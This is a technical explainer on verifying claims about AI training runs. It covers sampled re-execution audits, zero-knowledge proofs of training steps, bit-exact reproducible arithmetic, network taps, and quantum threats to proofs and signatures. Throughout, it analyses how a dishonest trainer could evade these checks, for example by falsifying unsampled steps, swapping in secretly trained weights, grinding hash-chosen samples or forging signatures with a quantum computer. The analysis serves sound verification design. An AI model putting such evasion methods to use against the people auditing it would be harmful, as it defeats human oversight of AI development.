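The 2023 paper also covers undeclared runs. At random times, each chip would hash the weights in its memory, and the trainer would have to match every hash to a declared run. For a company with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, inspecting about 770 of them a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run at twice the EU threshold within 30 days of its end.

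### What a quantum computer could attack

If the hash function is collision-resistant, the trainer can't feasibly swap a checkpoint after learning which segments the auditor picked, because it would need a second checkpoint with the same hash. The record contains no elliptic-curve points that the trainer could attack with Shor's algorithm. The auditor's choices also come from outside the record, so the trainer can't use a quantum search to find favorable ones, as it could with a STARK.

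A trainer with a quantum computer could search for a hash collision while preparing the record, but a 384-bit hash would guard against this. If the trainer gets a quantum computer only after publishing the hash, it has to find different data that produces the same hash. Even for a 256-bit hash, this would take Grover's algorithm about 2¹²⁸ steps.

### How many segments to check

Suppose a fraction f of the segments is false. A random segment is honest with probability 1 − f, so k random segments are all honest with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. The auditor therefore catches the trainer with probability

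1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If 1% of the segments are false and the auditor checks 1,000, the trainer escapes detection with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, regardless of the run's length. But if only one step in 100,000 is false and the auditor checks 1,000 single steps, it catches the trainer about 1% of the time.

| Segments checked | 1% false | 0.1% false | One false in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
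| 100 | 63% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% | 1% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% | 3% |

The chance of catching a single false step is about equal to the share of the run that the auditor re-runs, so longer segments don't solve the problem.

Omitting a single step would hardly change a compute total. But a trainer could use one false step to replace its weights with those of a secretly trained model, and all the later steps would re-run correctly. The auditor therefore also needs tests that cover every checkpoint and take less compute than re-running.

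Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) describe such a test in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. A language model predicts text slightly better just after training on it, and the effect then fades. The auditor can measure this effect on a small sample of the data at each checkpoint. In an experiment with GPT-2 (124 million weights), they joined two separate training runs and presented them as one. The weights changed abruptly at the join, and the model after the join showed no memorization of the data from before it. Testing 1% of the data would add about 1.3% to the compute of the original run.

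These tests have no proof of soundness. Choi and colleagues warn that they would miss a modest amount of undeclared data in a few segments, which could be enough to plant a backdoor.

### Why the record has to be frozen first

A trainer that knew the auditor's 1,000 steps in advance could compute those honestly and invent the other 99,000. A predictable rule for choosing segments has a similar weakness, so random choices are safer. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), an early system for showing who trained a model, used a predictable rule. It re-ran the segments in which the weights changed most, because its designers expected false segments to stand out.

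Choosing the segments by hashing the record, as in the Fiat–Shamir transform, would also be risky with so few samples. If 1% of the segments are false and the hash selects 300, the record escapes detection about 5% of the time. The trainer could keep changing an unimportant detail and rehashing until the record escapes, which would take about 20 tries on average.

Newer designs use public randomness that doesn't exist until the record is frozen. In *ReplayAudit* (2026), the auditor confirms receiving the final hashes, then uses the next number from drand, a public service that regularly publishes random values. *SciCheck* (2026) suggests using the hash of the next block on a blockchain. *SciCheck* draws segments after each pass through the data, so the trainer can delete the checkpoints that weren't drawn. Deleting them saves a lot of storage, since 100 checkpoints of a 32-billion-weight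 model take up about 38 terabytes, but it also means nobody can draw a fresh sample years later.

An audit can still depend on elliptic curves through its random source. drand signs its values with a key on BLS12-381, so a trainer with a quantum computer could recover the key, predict the next value and put false steps where the auditor won't look. To prevent this, the auditor can pick its own random number, publish a hash of it before the trainer freezes the record, and afterwards combine the number with drand's value to choose which steps to re-run.

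The data order has to be fixed early too, because a trainer that could choose its data afterwards might look for data that seem to lead to the weights it already has. Choi and colleagues derive the random seed from a hash of the whole data set, and the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of the data gives a completely different order. This doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because its data don't exist before the run.

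### Getting two machines to agree

An honest re-run may not match the record, because the order of floating-point additions varies between chips. A verifier can instead accept any result close enough to the recorded checkpoint, as *Proof-of-Learning* did. *SciCheck* still measures the distance between the two results. Such a check rejects honest trainers if its tolerance is too tight and accepts false segments if it is too loose. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that existing checks could be fooled and that nobody understands the noise in training well enough to design a provably robust check.

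Making the results identical is safer, and lets the auditor simply compare hashes. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* does this by having the trainer and auditor calculate with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each operation in the network. The extra precision lets rounding remove most differences between chips, but not all. For example, if one chip gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in close cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

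With this method, three types of Nvidia chip produced exactly the same weights for an image-recognition network with 23 million weights and for a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the rounding records for GPT-2 took up about 20 megabytes per step. For a network like the one Kaizen was tested on, training and auditing took 6 seconds per step, compared with Kaizen's original 22 minutes of proving.

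*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) instead makes every chip add numbers in the same order. Its software library, RepOps, comes from Gensyn, a decentralised machine learning company. With RepOps, training a language model with about 1 billion weights took 67% longer on an A100, and training a much smaller model took about four times as long. The library supported only 32-bit numbers and a single GPU, while large training runs use thousands of GPUs and mostly 16-bit numbers.

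*OPEN-1B* (2026) removes the single-GPU limit. Its developers fixed the order of additions within each chip and between machines, so that anyone can replay any step of a distributed run, bit for bit, on one ordinary machine. They released the data, the code and every checkpoint, and propose that many volunteers each check a few steps until together they have covered the whole run.

Exact replay of inference may not require changing how the chips work. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduced the rounding of several Nvidia chips in software and got identical outputs without using the same hardware. The auditor needs a record of details such as the chip type, the software versions and how many requests the chip processed together. Cankaya also argues that exact matching prevents a company from hiding messages or undeclared work within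 the differences that an approximate check allows. Extending the method to training would let developers train models at their usual speed.

### Where the re-running takes place

To re-run samples, the auditor's computer needs the real weights and data, which a trainer may not want to hand over. A regulator could send an auditing firm bound to secrecy, but rival governments would hardly trust each other's auditors or chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call a computing facility that both sides trust "a tall order".

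In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya proposes a design in which the two sides never have to trust the same digital chip. Devices on the network cables hash all traffic in and out of the monitored machines. The trainer keeps the traffic, and only the hashes leave the building. When the auditor challenges some of the hashes, the trainer feeds the matching data into an isolated room in its own data centre.

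The room contains at least three computers, one trusted by the trainer, one by the auditor and one by a third party. Each receives the same data through optical splitters, which are simple enough to inspect under a microscope. Each repeats the calculation, and nothing leaves the room unless all of them agree. Since no government makes AI chips that are both fast and fully trusted, each computer can pass the heavy computation to an ordinary chip. It gives that chip the inputs but withholds the claimed result, so the chip can't copy it.

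A mismatch doesn't prove cheating, because a cosmic ray can flip a bit and audit software can have bugs. The audit deters nobody if a cheater can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but treating every error as a violation would soon wreck an agreement. Cankaya wants both sides to test the system for typical false alarms and agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch.

The design is still a draft and suits inference better than training. Groups of a few hundred chips can serve a model with little outside traffic, but a training run may need a monitored boundary around an entire cluster. Cankaya would start with re-execution, then replace the isolated room with zero-knowledge proofs of the sampled work if the proofs become the better choice.

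### Costs and evidence compared with proofs

Re-running 1,000 of 100,000 steps takes 1% of the original compute. For a $100 million run, that costs about $1 million, compared with the earlier estimate of roughly $14 billion for a complete hash-based proof. Reproducible arithmetic could cost more than the audit, because a slowdown like RepOps's 67% would apply to the entire run. The trainer also has to store the checkpoints until the auditor has finished with them.

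Re-execution is more flexible than a proof, which covers only the statement its program was written to check. An auditor with access to the committed data can ask new questions later, such as whether the examples came from another model. In a workload audit, the auditor can also see which loss each sampled step used.

The main disadvantage is that a successful audit convinces only people who trust the auditor. A third party who doubts the result has to repeat the check, which requires access to the secret data and either suitable chips or software that imitates them. *OVIG* (2026) has several committee members re-run the samples and accepts the majority's verdict, but outsiders have to trust the majority. With *OPEN-1B*, outsiders can check the run themselves, but only because its developers gave up secrecy.

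Evidence of cheating is easier to pass on. In a method by Arun and colleagues, two companies perform the same training run. If their final hashes differ, each sends a referee the hashes of 20 evenly spaced checkpoints, and the referee finds the first interval where they disagree. The companies repeat this within that interval, and five rounds are enough to isolate one step in a million. They then compare hashes within that step to narrow the dispute to a single operation, such as a matrix multiplication, which the referee can re-run on a small computer. The whole process requires each company to repeat less than 6% of the run.

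A court could use the same procedure to settle a dispute between a trainer and an auditor without re-running much of the training. The procedure works only if at least one side is honest, because if both report the same false result, the court has no disagreement to trace and accepts it.

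## Sampled hash-based proofs of a frontier training run

Re-running samples takes little computation, but the auditor's computers have to handle the real weights and data. The trainer could instead re-run the sampled steps itself and give the auditor a zero-knowledge proof of each one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, of the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab and Sorbonne University, proposed such a design in June 2026. It covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about three years, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips.

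### The public record

Before training, the trainer publishes a hash that covers the data set, the starting weights and a specification of one training step. The specification lists every layer and its dimensions, the number formats, the order in which chips add numbers, how machines exchange data, and the random seed. The auditor sees only the specification's hash. The auditor also commits to a secret random number, the audit seed, which will later select the samples.

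At every step, the trainer publishes Merkle roots of six arrays per layer: the layer's input and output, and four arrays from its attention mechanism, which relates each token to the earlier ones. In the worked example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and 126 layers, so the trainer publishes 756 roots per step. The trainer hashes each step's roots together with the previous step's result, so it can't insert, remove or reorder steps later. After the last step, the auditor signs the final hash to fix the record, and only then reveals the seed.

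These roots don't show which computation the machines performed. A trainer could train a large model and publish a consistent record of a smaller one. The design therefore places a device on the cables between machines to hash their traffic. The trainer must then show that the values in its record match those hashes. Machines that share a training run exchange data at every step, so the device can also count the steps.

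Ideally, this device is a passive tap that the auditor owns. A quicker option is a programmable network card in the trainer's own machines, which signs its hashes with a built-in key, but the auditor has to trust the card's manufacturer. Neither device captures traffic between chips inside one machine.

### The three proofs

The trainer makes the first proof, the genesis proof, before the main run. The auditor picks random examples from the committed data set. The trainer runs one training step on them from the starting weights and proves that it followed the specification. The trainer can't prepare the result in advance because it doesn't know which examples the auditor will pick. The genesis proof doesn't establish that the starting weights were untrained, so a trainer could still hide earlier training compute in them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave that check to a later version.

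Step proofs cover the steps that the audit seed selects. For each selected step, the trainer reloads the weights, repeats the step on its GPUs, and gives the resulting numbers to the zkVM as private hints. The zkVM checks the hints against the published roots, then checks the arithmetic that connects them. Each layer's output must have the same root as the next layer's input, and the new weights must follow from the old weights and the gradients. Recursion merges all these proofs into one.

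The third proof, an ex-ante attestation, enforces a limit the trainer declared before the run, such as a maximum number of FLOP. Each step proof updates a compute counter, like the one in a running proof, and checks it against the limit. This adds fewer than 100 constraints. But the counter is fully reliable only if proofs cover every step. With sampling, the compute claim depends on the sampled steps matching the specification and on the network device counting the steps correctly.

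An audit of compute alone might cost only $15,000 to $25,000, because several ways of hiding compute are easy to detect. If the model is wider than declared, its weight arrays have the wrong shape, and the first opening fails. A model deeper than declared produces the wrong gradients and more traffic. If the trainer used ten times as much data as it declared, two random openings detect the excess with 99% probability. Extra steps increase the traffic count.

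This list omits a trainer who swaps in weights from a secret run in a single false step. Sampled proofs would probably miss that step, as would re-running samples, so the auditor would still need a test that covers every checkpoint.

### Proving the chip's own rounding

Unlike the fixed-point provers, this design proves the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic, so its results can match a record of ordinary training. GPUs typically multiply numbers in BF16 and add the products in FP32, a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits. A zkVM could run software that emulates this arithmetic, but each multiply-add would take about 1,000 processor cycles. The design therefore gives the zkVM precompiles, which are ready-made sets of constraints for particular operations.

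A precompile represents a floating-point number as three whole numbers: its sign, its exponent and its significant digits. To multiply 1.5 by 2.5, for example, it writes them as 192/128 and 2 × 160/128. The constraints check that 192 × 160 = 30,720 and that the product's exponent is the sum of the two exponents. The result is 2 × 30,720/16,384, or 3.75. FP32 has enough digits to hold the product of two BF16 numbers exactly.

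Addition can require rounding. If the running sum is 16,777,216 (2²⁴), adding 1 gives 16,777,217, which needs 25 significant binary digits. FP32 holds only 24, and the two nearest FP32 values, 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, are equally close. The usual rule picks the one whose last significant binary digit is 0, so the sum stays at 16,777,216. The constraints check that the trainer applied this rule. Since they involve only whole numbers, an ordinary STARK over a 31-bit field can prove that they hold. A multiply-add takes about 90 constraints in total.

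Functions of a single BF16 number take less work. The format has only 65,536 values, so a table can list every input with its output, and each lookup takes about 15 constraints.

Chip types add and round differently, so each needs its own precompile. Cankaya's software imitation of Nvidia chips suggests developers can write down these rules. A precompile that matches a real chip's arithmetic exactly may still need more than 90 constraints.

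### The cost for a 405-billion-weight model

Freivalds' check doesn't work here, because its two sides round differently and correctly computed products would fail. Instead, the auditor picks 4,605 random entries of each matrix product, and the proof recomputes each one. If 1% of the entries are false, the chance that all 4,605 samples miss them is about 10⁻²⁰. Attention outputs take more work to recompute, so the auditor samples only 500 per layer. If 1% of those outputs are false, the chance that the samples miss them all is about 0.7%.

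The number of constraints for one training step follows from the model's dimensions:

1. Take one of the seven weight matrices in a layer, with 16,384 rows and columns. Each entry of its forward product is a sum of 16,384 multiply-adds. The backward pass has two more products, whose entries take 16,384 and 2,048 multiply-adds. The total is 34,816.
2. Multiplying by 90 constraints and 4,605 samples gives 1.44 × 10¹⁰ constraints for this matrix.
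3. All seven matrices take 1.34 × 10¹¹. Attention and the other functions bring the layer to about 2.1 × 10¹¹.
4. The 126 layers take about 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints.
5. At a million constraints per second on each of 1,024 GPUs, the proof takes about 7 hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, it costs about $14,000.

Few of the figures in the proposal are measurements:

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from reproducible arithmetic | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights and eight H100 chips |
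| Slowdown from hashing during training | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for optimised code; a simpler version added 1.6–3.3% |
| Total training overhead | 2–10% | Sum of the two rows above |
| Constraints per multiply-add | 90 | Estimate, with a range of 50 to 150 |
| Proving speed per GPU | 1 million constraints per second | Assumption based on RISC Zero, possibly optimistic |
| Constraints per step | 2.6 × 10¹³ | Calculated from the estimates |
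| Proving time on 1,024 GPUs | About 7 hours | Calculated from the estimates |
| Size of the merged proof | About 200 kilobytes | Estimate, close to the measured size of RISC Zero's proofs |

Most of the training overhead comes from making the GPUs add numbers in a fixed order, which slows the backward pass of attention by 23–82%, depending on sequence length. The slowdown for the whole run is far below RepOps's 67%, probably because results only have to match between chips of the same type. But the test used only one way of dividing a model among chips. Frontier runs usually also split individual matrix products between the chips in a machine, and the available reproducible settings for this reduce communication speed by 64–89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose custom software to avoid this loss.

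The estimated proving cost looks too low for a real step, because it assumes 2,048 tokens and frontier runs use millions per step. With 4 million tokens, each entry of a weight gradient is a sum of 4 million products, and the total rises to about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ constraints. Proving them would take 17 days on 1,024 GPUs and cost over $800,000. The auditor could sample one group of 2,048 tokens within the step, but this would check only about a two-thousandth of it.

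The estimate also seems to omit some hashing. Recomputing one entry requires a row of one matrix and a column of another, and the proof has to hash all these values to match them to the published roots. At eight values and 75 constraints per Poseidon call, this adds about 300,000 constraints to the 1.5 million for a sum of 16,384 multiply-adds.

Proving exact rounding is very slow, even by the original estimate. Training on 2,048 tokens takes about 12 seconds of GPU time, and the proof takes about two million times as long. If someone extended a fixed-point prover as fast as Sable to training, it would need about half an hour on one GPU and would check every entry. The floating-point design is practical only because it leaves nearly all of the run unproved. Training in 8-bit integers would make Freivalds' check usable again, but according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, no frontier model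 uses this format throughout pre-training.

### How a false run could escape

The security analysis adds the probabilities of several separate failures. The table applies this analysis to 1,000 sampled steps, assuming that 1% of the steps are false and that each false step contains a matrix product with 1% of its entries false. It also assumes that the auditor checks all 126 layers, and it leaves out the weaker sampling of attention outputs.

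| Failure | Probability |
|---|---|
| Commitment: the trainer opens a root to two different values | Negligible with a secure hash |
| Sampling of steps: the auditor picks only honest steps | 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Sampling within a step: the auditor picks a false step but only correct entries | At most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Proof system: the zkVM's verifier accepts a false statement | About 10⁻²⁶, at RISC Zero's 96 bits |
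| Seed: the trainer learns it early, or the auditor changes it later | Negligible with a secure commitment |
| Signature: the trainer forges the auditor's signature on another record | Negligible with a secure signature scheme |

The sampling of steps dominates the sum. Raising the proof system's security from 96 to 128 bits would have no noticeable effect, but sampling 2,000 steps instead of 1,000 would reduce the chance of escaping detection to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore describe their scheme as "detection-grade". An attacker with today's computers would do best to falsify only a few steps and hope that the auditor misses them.

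The figure of 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ also requires complete proofs of 1,000 steps, which would cost about $14 million, or 14% of a $100 million training budget. The proposed audit costs $326,000 and consists of 10,000 checks of single operations, 500 of half a layer (one layer's forward or backward pass), 100 of six layers in one direction, and only 10 of complete steps. This is enough to catch large deviations. But if 1% of the steps each had one false matrix product among roughly 2,600, the 10,000 single-operation checks would have only about a 4% chance of hitting a false product.

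Hardware errors could make honest runs fail the audit. Large clusters have a silent error, such as a flipped bit, about once every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. A run of 10 million GPU-hours would have 100 to 1,000 such errors. If it had 100,000 steps, a sample of 1,000 would include one to ten affected steps on average. When the trainer repeated those steps without the error, the results wouldn't match the published roots. If the auditor excused up to ten failures, a trainer that had falsified 1% of its steps would pass more than half the time.

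Storage is also a difficulty. One copy of the model's weights takes 810 gigabytes, and the proposal includes storage for the latest 100 copies, or 81 terabytes. If the auditor reveals the seed only after the run, they could ask for any step, and keeping all 100,000 copies would take 81 petabytes. The trainer could instead recompute steps from occasional checkpoints, or the auditor could use a separate seed for each stretch of the run and finish checking that stretch before the trainer deletes its data. If the trainer can't open a sampled step, the auditor has to reject the run, since drawing another step would let a trainer hide cheating by deleting the evidence.

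### What a quantum computer would change

A quantum computer would not make the step proofs easy to forge, because they depend only on hashes. But the design allows an optional Groth16 wrapper around the merged proof, which is pairing-based. A forger who used a quantum computer to recover the wrapper's trapdoor could produce a proof that all 1,000 sampled steps passed, without proving any of them. The proof-system term would rise from about 10⁻²⁶ to 1, and sampling more steps wouldn't lower it. Against such a forger, the wrapper would replace sampling as the weakest part of the design.

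Even without the wrapper, the STARK doesn't protect the auditor's signature on the final record. The proposal doesn't name a signature scheme, but if the auditor used a common elliptic-curve scheme, a trainer with a quantum computer could recover the signing key. After learning the seed, the trainer could write a new record whose false steps fall outside the sample, and sign it as the auditor. An auditor who had kept the original final hash would notice, but a court that had only the signature might not. The auditor could prevent this by signing with ML-DSA or SLH-DSA.

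The network cards have a similar weakness if their built-in keys use elliptic curves, because a trainer with a quantum computer could sign hashes of traffic that the machines never sent. Such keys may be hard to replace in cards already in use. An auditor-owned tap doesn't need the manufacturer's key, but it still needs a quantum-resistant way to authenticate its reports. The auditor should also commit to the seed with a salted hash, because a quantum computer could recover the seed from an ElGamal-style commitment during the run.

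The trainer's own roots use Poseidon, which is riskier than SHA-256 for a permanent record. The trainer could also publish a SHA-256 hash of each array next to its Poseidon root. This wouldn't strengthen the proofs, but it would give an auditor with access to the data a more reliable record to check it against.

### Open problems and work since June 2026

The proposal lists thirteen open problems. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think the riskiest is proving backpropagation, which computes the gradients. zkDL has done this for a network with 10 million weights, but in fixed-point arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre's team first aims to prove gradients that match the GPU's bit for bit, for a language-model-style network with at least a million weights. If this is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

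The network device also needs work. Nvidia's communication software divides arrays into pieces in ways that depend on its settings, and often sends partial sums, so nobody can yet reliably match the traffic to the arrays in the record. The device would also have to hash at least 50 gigabytes per second on a fast link, while Nvidia's BlueField-3 network card hashes about 10.

The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which include several of the largest current models. These send each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts, chosen based on the data. The trainer would have to commit to the choices at every step and prove that it used the experts with the highest scores. The work needed for an audit would depend mainly on the experts used per token, so a trillion-weight model might take much less work to audit than its size suggests.

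The design also doesn't cover reinforcement learning. To cover it, the trainer would have to prove that the committed model produced its training examples from a committed random seed, and that the scores were correct. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and programming tasks that a fixed rule can score. If a model gave the scores instead, the trainer would also have to prove how it trained that model.

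Nobody seems to have published a prototype or a detailed rebuttal by early December 2026. In November, Xia and colleagues reported measurements of six provers, all of which still converted models to whole-number or fixed-point arithmetic. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May research meeting, listed evidence about training, including the amount of compute, as future work.

Related work has made more progress on the network device. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) specify the kind of traffic-hashing device that Cankaya's re-execution design needs at the edge of a data centre. They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. But the device covers only outside links, and they leave the links between machines to a later paper.

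Cankaya also doubts that a limit on total FLOP would be enough for an agreement between rival governments, because it reveals little about what a model was trained to do or how people use it. He wants evidence that identifies each computation. The step records in this design could provide some of that evidence for training, but not for models already in use.

Wang, one of the design's three authors, has received funding to continue the project. According to Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), the first goal is to prove limits on pre-training compute. Wang plans to work on the theory and on computer-checked security proofs while other team members build prototypes. If the project fails, the most likely reason, according to the page, is that the team finds only secure protocols that are too expensive or affordable ones that an attacker can defeat.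 The $14 million and $326,000 audits already show this tension between security and cost.

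## How long a proof about training must stay unforgeable

A trainer can always publish a STARK without an elliptic-curve wrapper. Whether this is necessary depends on how long people will rely on the proof and how soon someone builds a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, one large and reliable enough to break the curves in use.

### New forgeries and lost evidence

Such a machine would harm pairing-based proofs in two ways. *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug*, Andreas Renz's 2026 analysis of deployed zero-knowledge systems, calls them forward forgery and retroactive trust erosion.

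In forward forgery, someone makes a new false proof and a verifier still in use accepts it. Suppose an auditor still accepts Groth16 proofs in 2034 and a trainer buys a copy of the trapdoor. The trainer can then use 10²⁶ FLOP and forge a proof that it used 10²⁴. This danger ends when the auditor stops accepting Groth16 proofs.

A break in the proof system undermines even true proofs made before it. Suppose a trainer proves in 2027 that a run used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a dispute about the run reaches a court in 2038. The proof still verifies and its claim is still true, but anyone with the trapdoor could have forged an equally convincing one the week before. The court can't tell a genuine proof from a forged one, so the proof is no longer evidence. Retiring the verifier doesn't solve this problem.

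### What a timestamp preserves

The court doubts only when the proof was made. If the trainer can show that it existed in 2027, when nobody could forge one, the proof is as convincing as it was then.

The trainer can hash the proof and publish the hash where nobody can alter it later. To backdate a forgery, an attacker would need to find a false proof with the same hash, which is infeasible even with a quantum computer.

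The evidence for the date must not depend on elliptic curves. Many timestamping services sign the hash and the date with an RSA or elliptic-curve key, and an attacker who recovers that key can sign any date. Recording the hash in a printed newspaper, in the logs of several independent auditors, or on Bitcoin's blockchain would avoid this. Rewriting Bitcoin's history means redoing an enormous amount of hashing, and Babbush and colleagues find that quantum computers pose no direct threat to that process. A trainer with an ordinary signed timestamp can have a second service sign it with a quantum-resistant key, as long as this happens before the first key becomes breakable.

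The hash should also cover the statement, the public parameters and the verifier version. In the earlier Groth16 example, the proof with A = 7, B = 11 and C = 9 fits any statement whose summary V is 10. If V were the compute total plus twice the data fingerprint, a total of 4 with a fingerprint of 3 and a total of 2 with a fingerprint of 4 would both fit. An attacker who can compute discrete logarithms could find such alternatives and attach a lower total to an old proof, at least if nobody asks to see data that match the new fingerprint.

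Some proofs will have no such record. A trainer might keep its proof private until somebody challenges it, or two governments might exchange proofs in confidence and later accuse each other of altering them. These proofs can still be timestamped without being disclosed, since a salted hash reveals nothing about the proof.

Timestamps become less useful as the break approaches, because its date may be secret. Babbush and colleagues expect quantum computing programmes to become less open as they get close to a capable machine, and think the first public sign of one might be thefts on a blockchain instead of an announcement. A timestamp from 2027 would then be much harder to dispute than one from 2032. Proofs on BN254 already have this problem. The companies that found weaknesses in deployed cryptography in late 2026 withheld the details, so a court couldn't easily establish when forging BN254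 proofs became practical.

### What it would take to break a 256-bit curve

Quantum computers make frequent errors, so designers combine many physical qubits into each reliable logical qubit. Most recent designs for breaking a 256-bit curve need 1,200 to 1,500 logical qubits. The number of physical qubits depends on the hardware.

Three teams published estimates in 2026 for quantum attacks on secp256k1, the curve that Bitcoin uses for signatures. Babbush and colleagues, mostly at Google, assumed superconducting circuits. In *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days*, Häner, Tripier and colleagues (2026) at IonQ designed an attack for the company's trapped-ion machines. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), mostly at the French company Alice & Bob, used cat qubits, which are superconducting qubits that rarely suffer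 one of the two main kinds of error.

| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, March | Under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | One error per 1,000 operations, each qubit linked to four neighbours |
| Häner and colleagues, September | 19,397 | 25.7 days per attempt | One error per 10,000 two-qubit operations, sustained for the whole run |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October | 29,588 | 61.8 minutes | Five phase flips per 10,000 operations, almost no bit flips |

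Each running time is the number of operations multiplied by the time per operation. Babbush and colleagues' faster circuit has 70 million Toffoli gates, which dominate its running time and take about 18 minutes at 15 microseconds each. IonQ's design has 75 million layers of measurements, which take 25.7 days at 29.5 milliseconds each.

The smaller machines depend on more demanding assumptions. IonQ has achieved the error rate its design assumes, but only on two ions, according to *IonQ Compiles Shor's Attack on secp256k1 Down to 19,397 Ions* (2026). If the rate were 1.5 errors per 10,000 operations instead of 1, the paper's conservative bound on the chance of a memory failure during the run would be 89%. Even at the assumed rate, an attempt succeeds only 63% of the time by the team's heuristic estimate, or 41% by its proven bound.

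Cat qubits have a different weakness, which is bit flips (a 0 turning into a 1, or the reverse). Designers suppress these by adding photons to each qubit, so that error correction mostly has to deal with phase flips, the other kind of error. For their attack on RSA, a common system that doesn't use elliptic curves, Pappalardo and colleagues need each qubit to go about 100 years between bit flips. The attacker can repeat a failed run, so this requirement depends on the size of a single run. A run against secp256k1 uses about a sixth as many qubit-hours as one against RSA, which suggests a requirement of roughly 17 years. The team writes that even the two months needed for a smaller test problem is far beyond anything measured so far. Their figure for secp256k1 is an upper bound, because they reused parts designed for RSA.

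No existing machine comes close to these specifications. As of April 2026, the largest number anyone had factored with Shor's algorithm on a quantum device was 15, according to *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computing with Trapped Ions* (2026). IonQ's current commercial machines have about 100 qubits. QuEra has demonstrated up to 96 logical qubits on a machine with 448 atoms, but with far too little error correction for tens of millions of operations.

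The figures for pairing-friendly curves are extrapolations. Babbush and colleagues made no rigorous estimate for these curves, but expect BN254 to take only moderately more work than secp256k1. BLS12-381 has 381-bit coordinates, so some parts of the quantum memory would need to be 50% larger. IonQ's circuits use the special form of secp256k1's prime, which BN254's prime lacks. In an earlier published design, the circuit for a general prime needed 84 million Toffoli gates instead of 58 million. If the gate count of IonQ's design rose by the same proportion, an attempt would take about 37 days.

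That delay would hardly matter to a forger, who needs only one successful run. Even if the machine took a year to finish that run, pairing-based proofs could no longer be used as evidence.

### Forecasts and official deadlines

IonQ plans to have 10,000 physical qubits in 2027 and a machine about as large as the one in its paper around 2028. The company profits from such expectations because it sells both quantum computers and protection against them. In its roadmap, IonQ promises a logical error rate below 10⁻⁷ for 2028, but the memory in its attack design needs a rate of about 10⁻¹¹.

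Other forecasts are later. In *Quantum-Safe Zero-Knowledge for Privacy*, a talk from IBM Research, Seiler (2026) expects fault-tolerant machines with 200 logical qubits by 2029, about a sixth of the number needed. In *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum*, Grover, Haile and colleagues (2026) find that the risk to RSA passes 50% between 2029 and 2032, depending on the scenario. Their results follow from growth rates they chose, and they are affiliated with a company that sells quantum-resistant products. In the Global Risk Institute's 2024 survey, experts put the chance of a capable machine within ten years at roughly one in five to one in three on average, but the survey predates the estimates above, which lowered the estimated hardware requirements.

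The range is therefore wide, from about 2028 to well after 2035. An auditor also might not get a public warning. Babbush and colleagues argue that a team could solve its main engineering problems before trying even a 32-bit curve, and might break a 256-bit curve soon afterwards.

Governments have set deadlines without waiting for a firm forecast:

| Authority | Earlier deadline | Later deadline |
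|---|---|---|
| US government, for its most sensitive civilian systems | Quantum-resistant key exchange by the end of 2030 | Quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031 |
| NIST, the US standards agency (draft) | Weaker vulnerable algorithms discouraged after 2030 | All vulnerable algorithms disallowed after 2035 |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Plans by 2028, high-priority upgrades by 2031 | Everything by 2035 |
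| EU | High-risk uses by the end of 2030 | Other uses by the end of 2035 |

The US government's dates come from the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order that covers encryption and signatures but doesn't mention proof systems. Regenscheid (2026) sets out NIST's proposal, which also covers key exchange and signatures. The NCSC's *Timelines for migration to post-quantum cryptography* calls its dates indicative, and Da Pieve (2026), in slides for the European Commission, presents the EU's dates as targets. A regulator that accepts proofs about training would probably have to set its own deadline. For a record that companies and governments will use in disputes, the EU's high-risk date of 2030 seems a better model than 2035.

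### Comparing lifetimes with the time available

A common planning rule, due to the cryptographer Michele Mosca, compares three periods. Let L be the time for which a proof must remain convincing, M the time needed to move to a quantum-resistant system, and Q the time until a capable quantum computer exists. The trainer keeps making vulnerable proofs until the move is complete, so the last of them must remain convincing until L + M years from now. Without timestamps, those proofs are safe only if

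L + M < Q.

Renz estimates M at three to five years, which covers specification, programming, auditing, deployment and the retirement of the old verifier. For a ten-year record, L + M is then 13 to 15 years. If that period starts in December 2026, a capable machine must not appear before about 2040.

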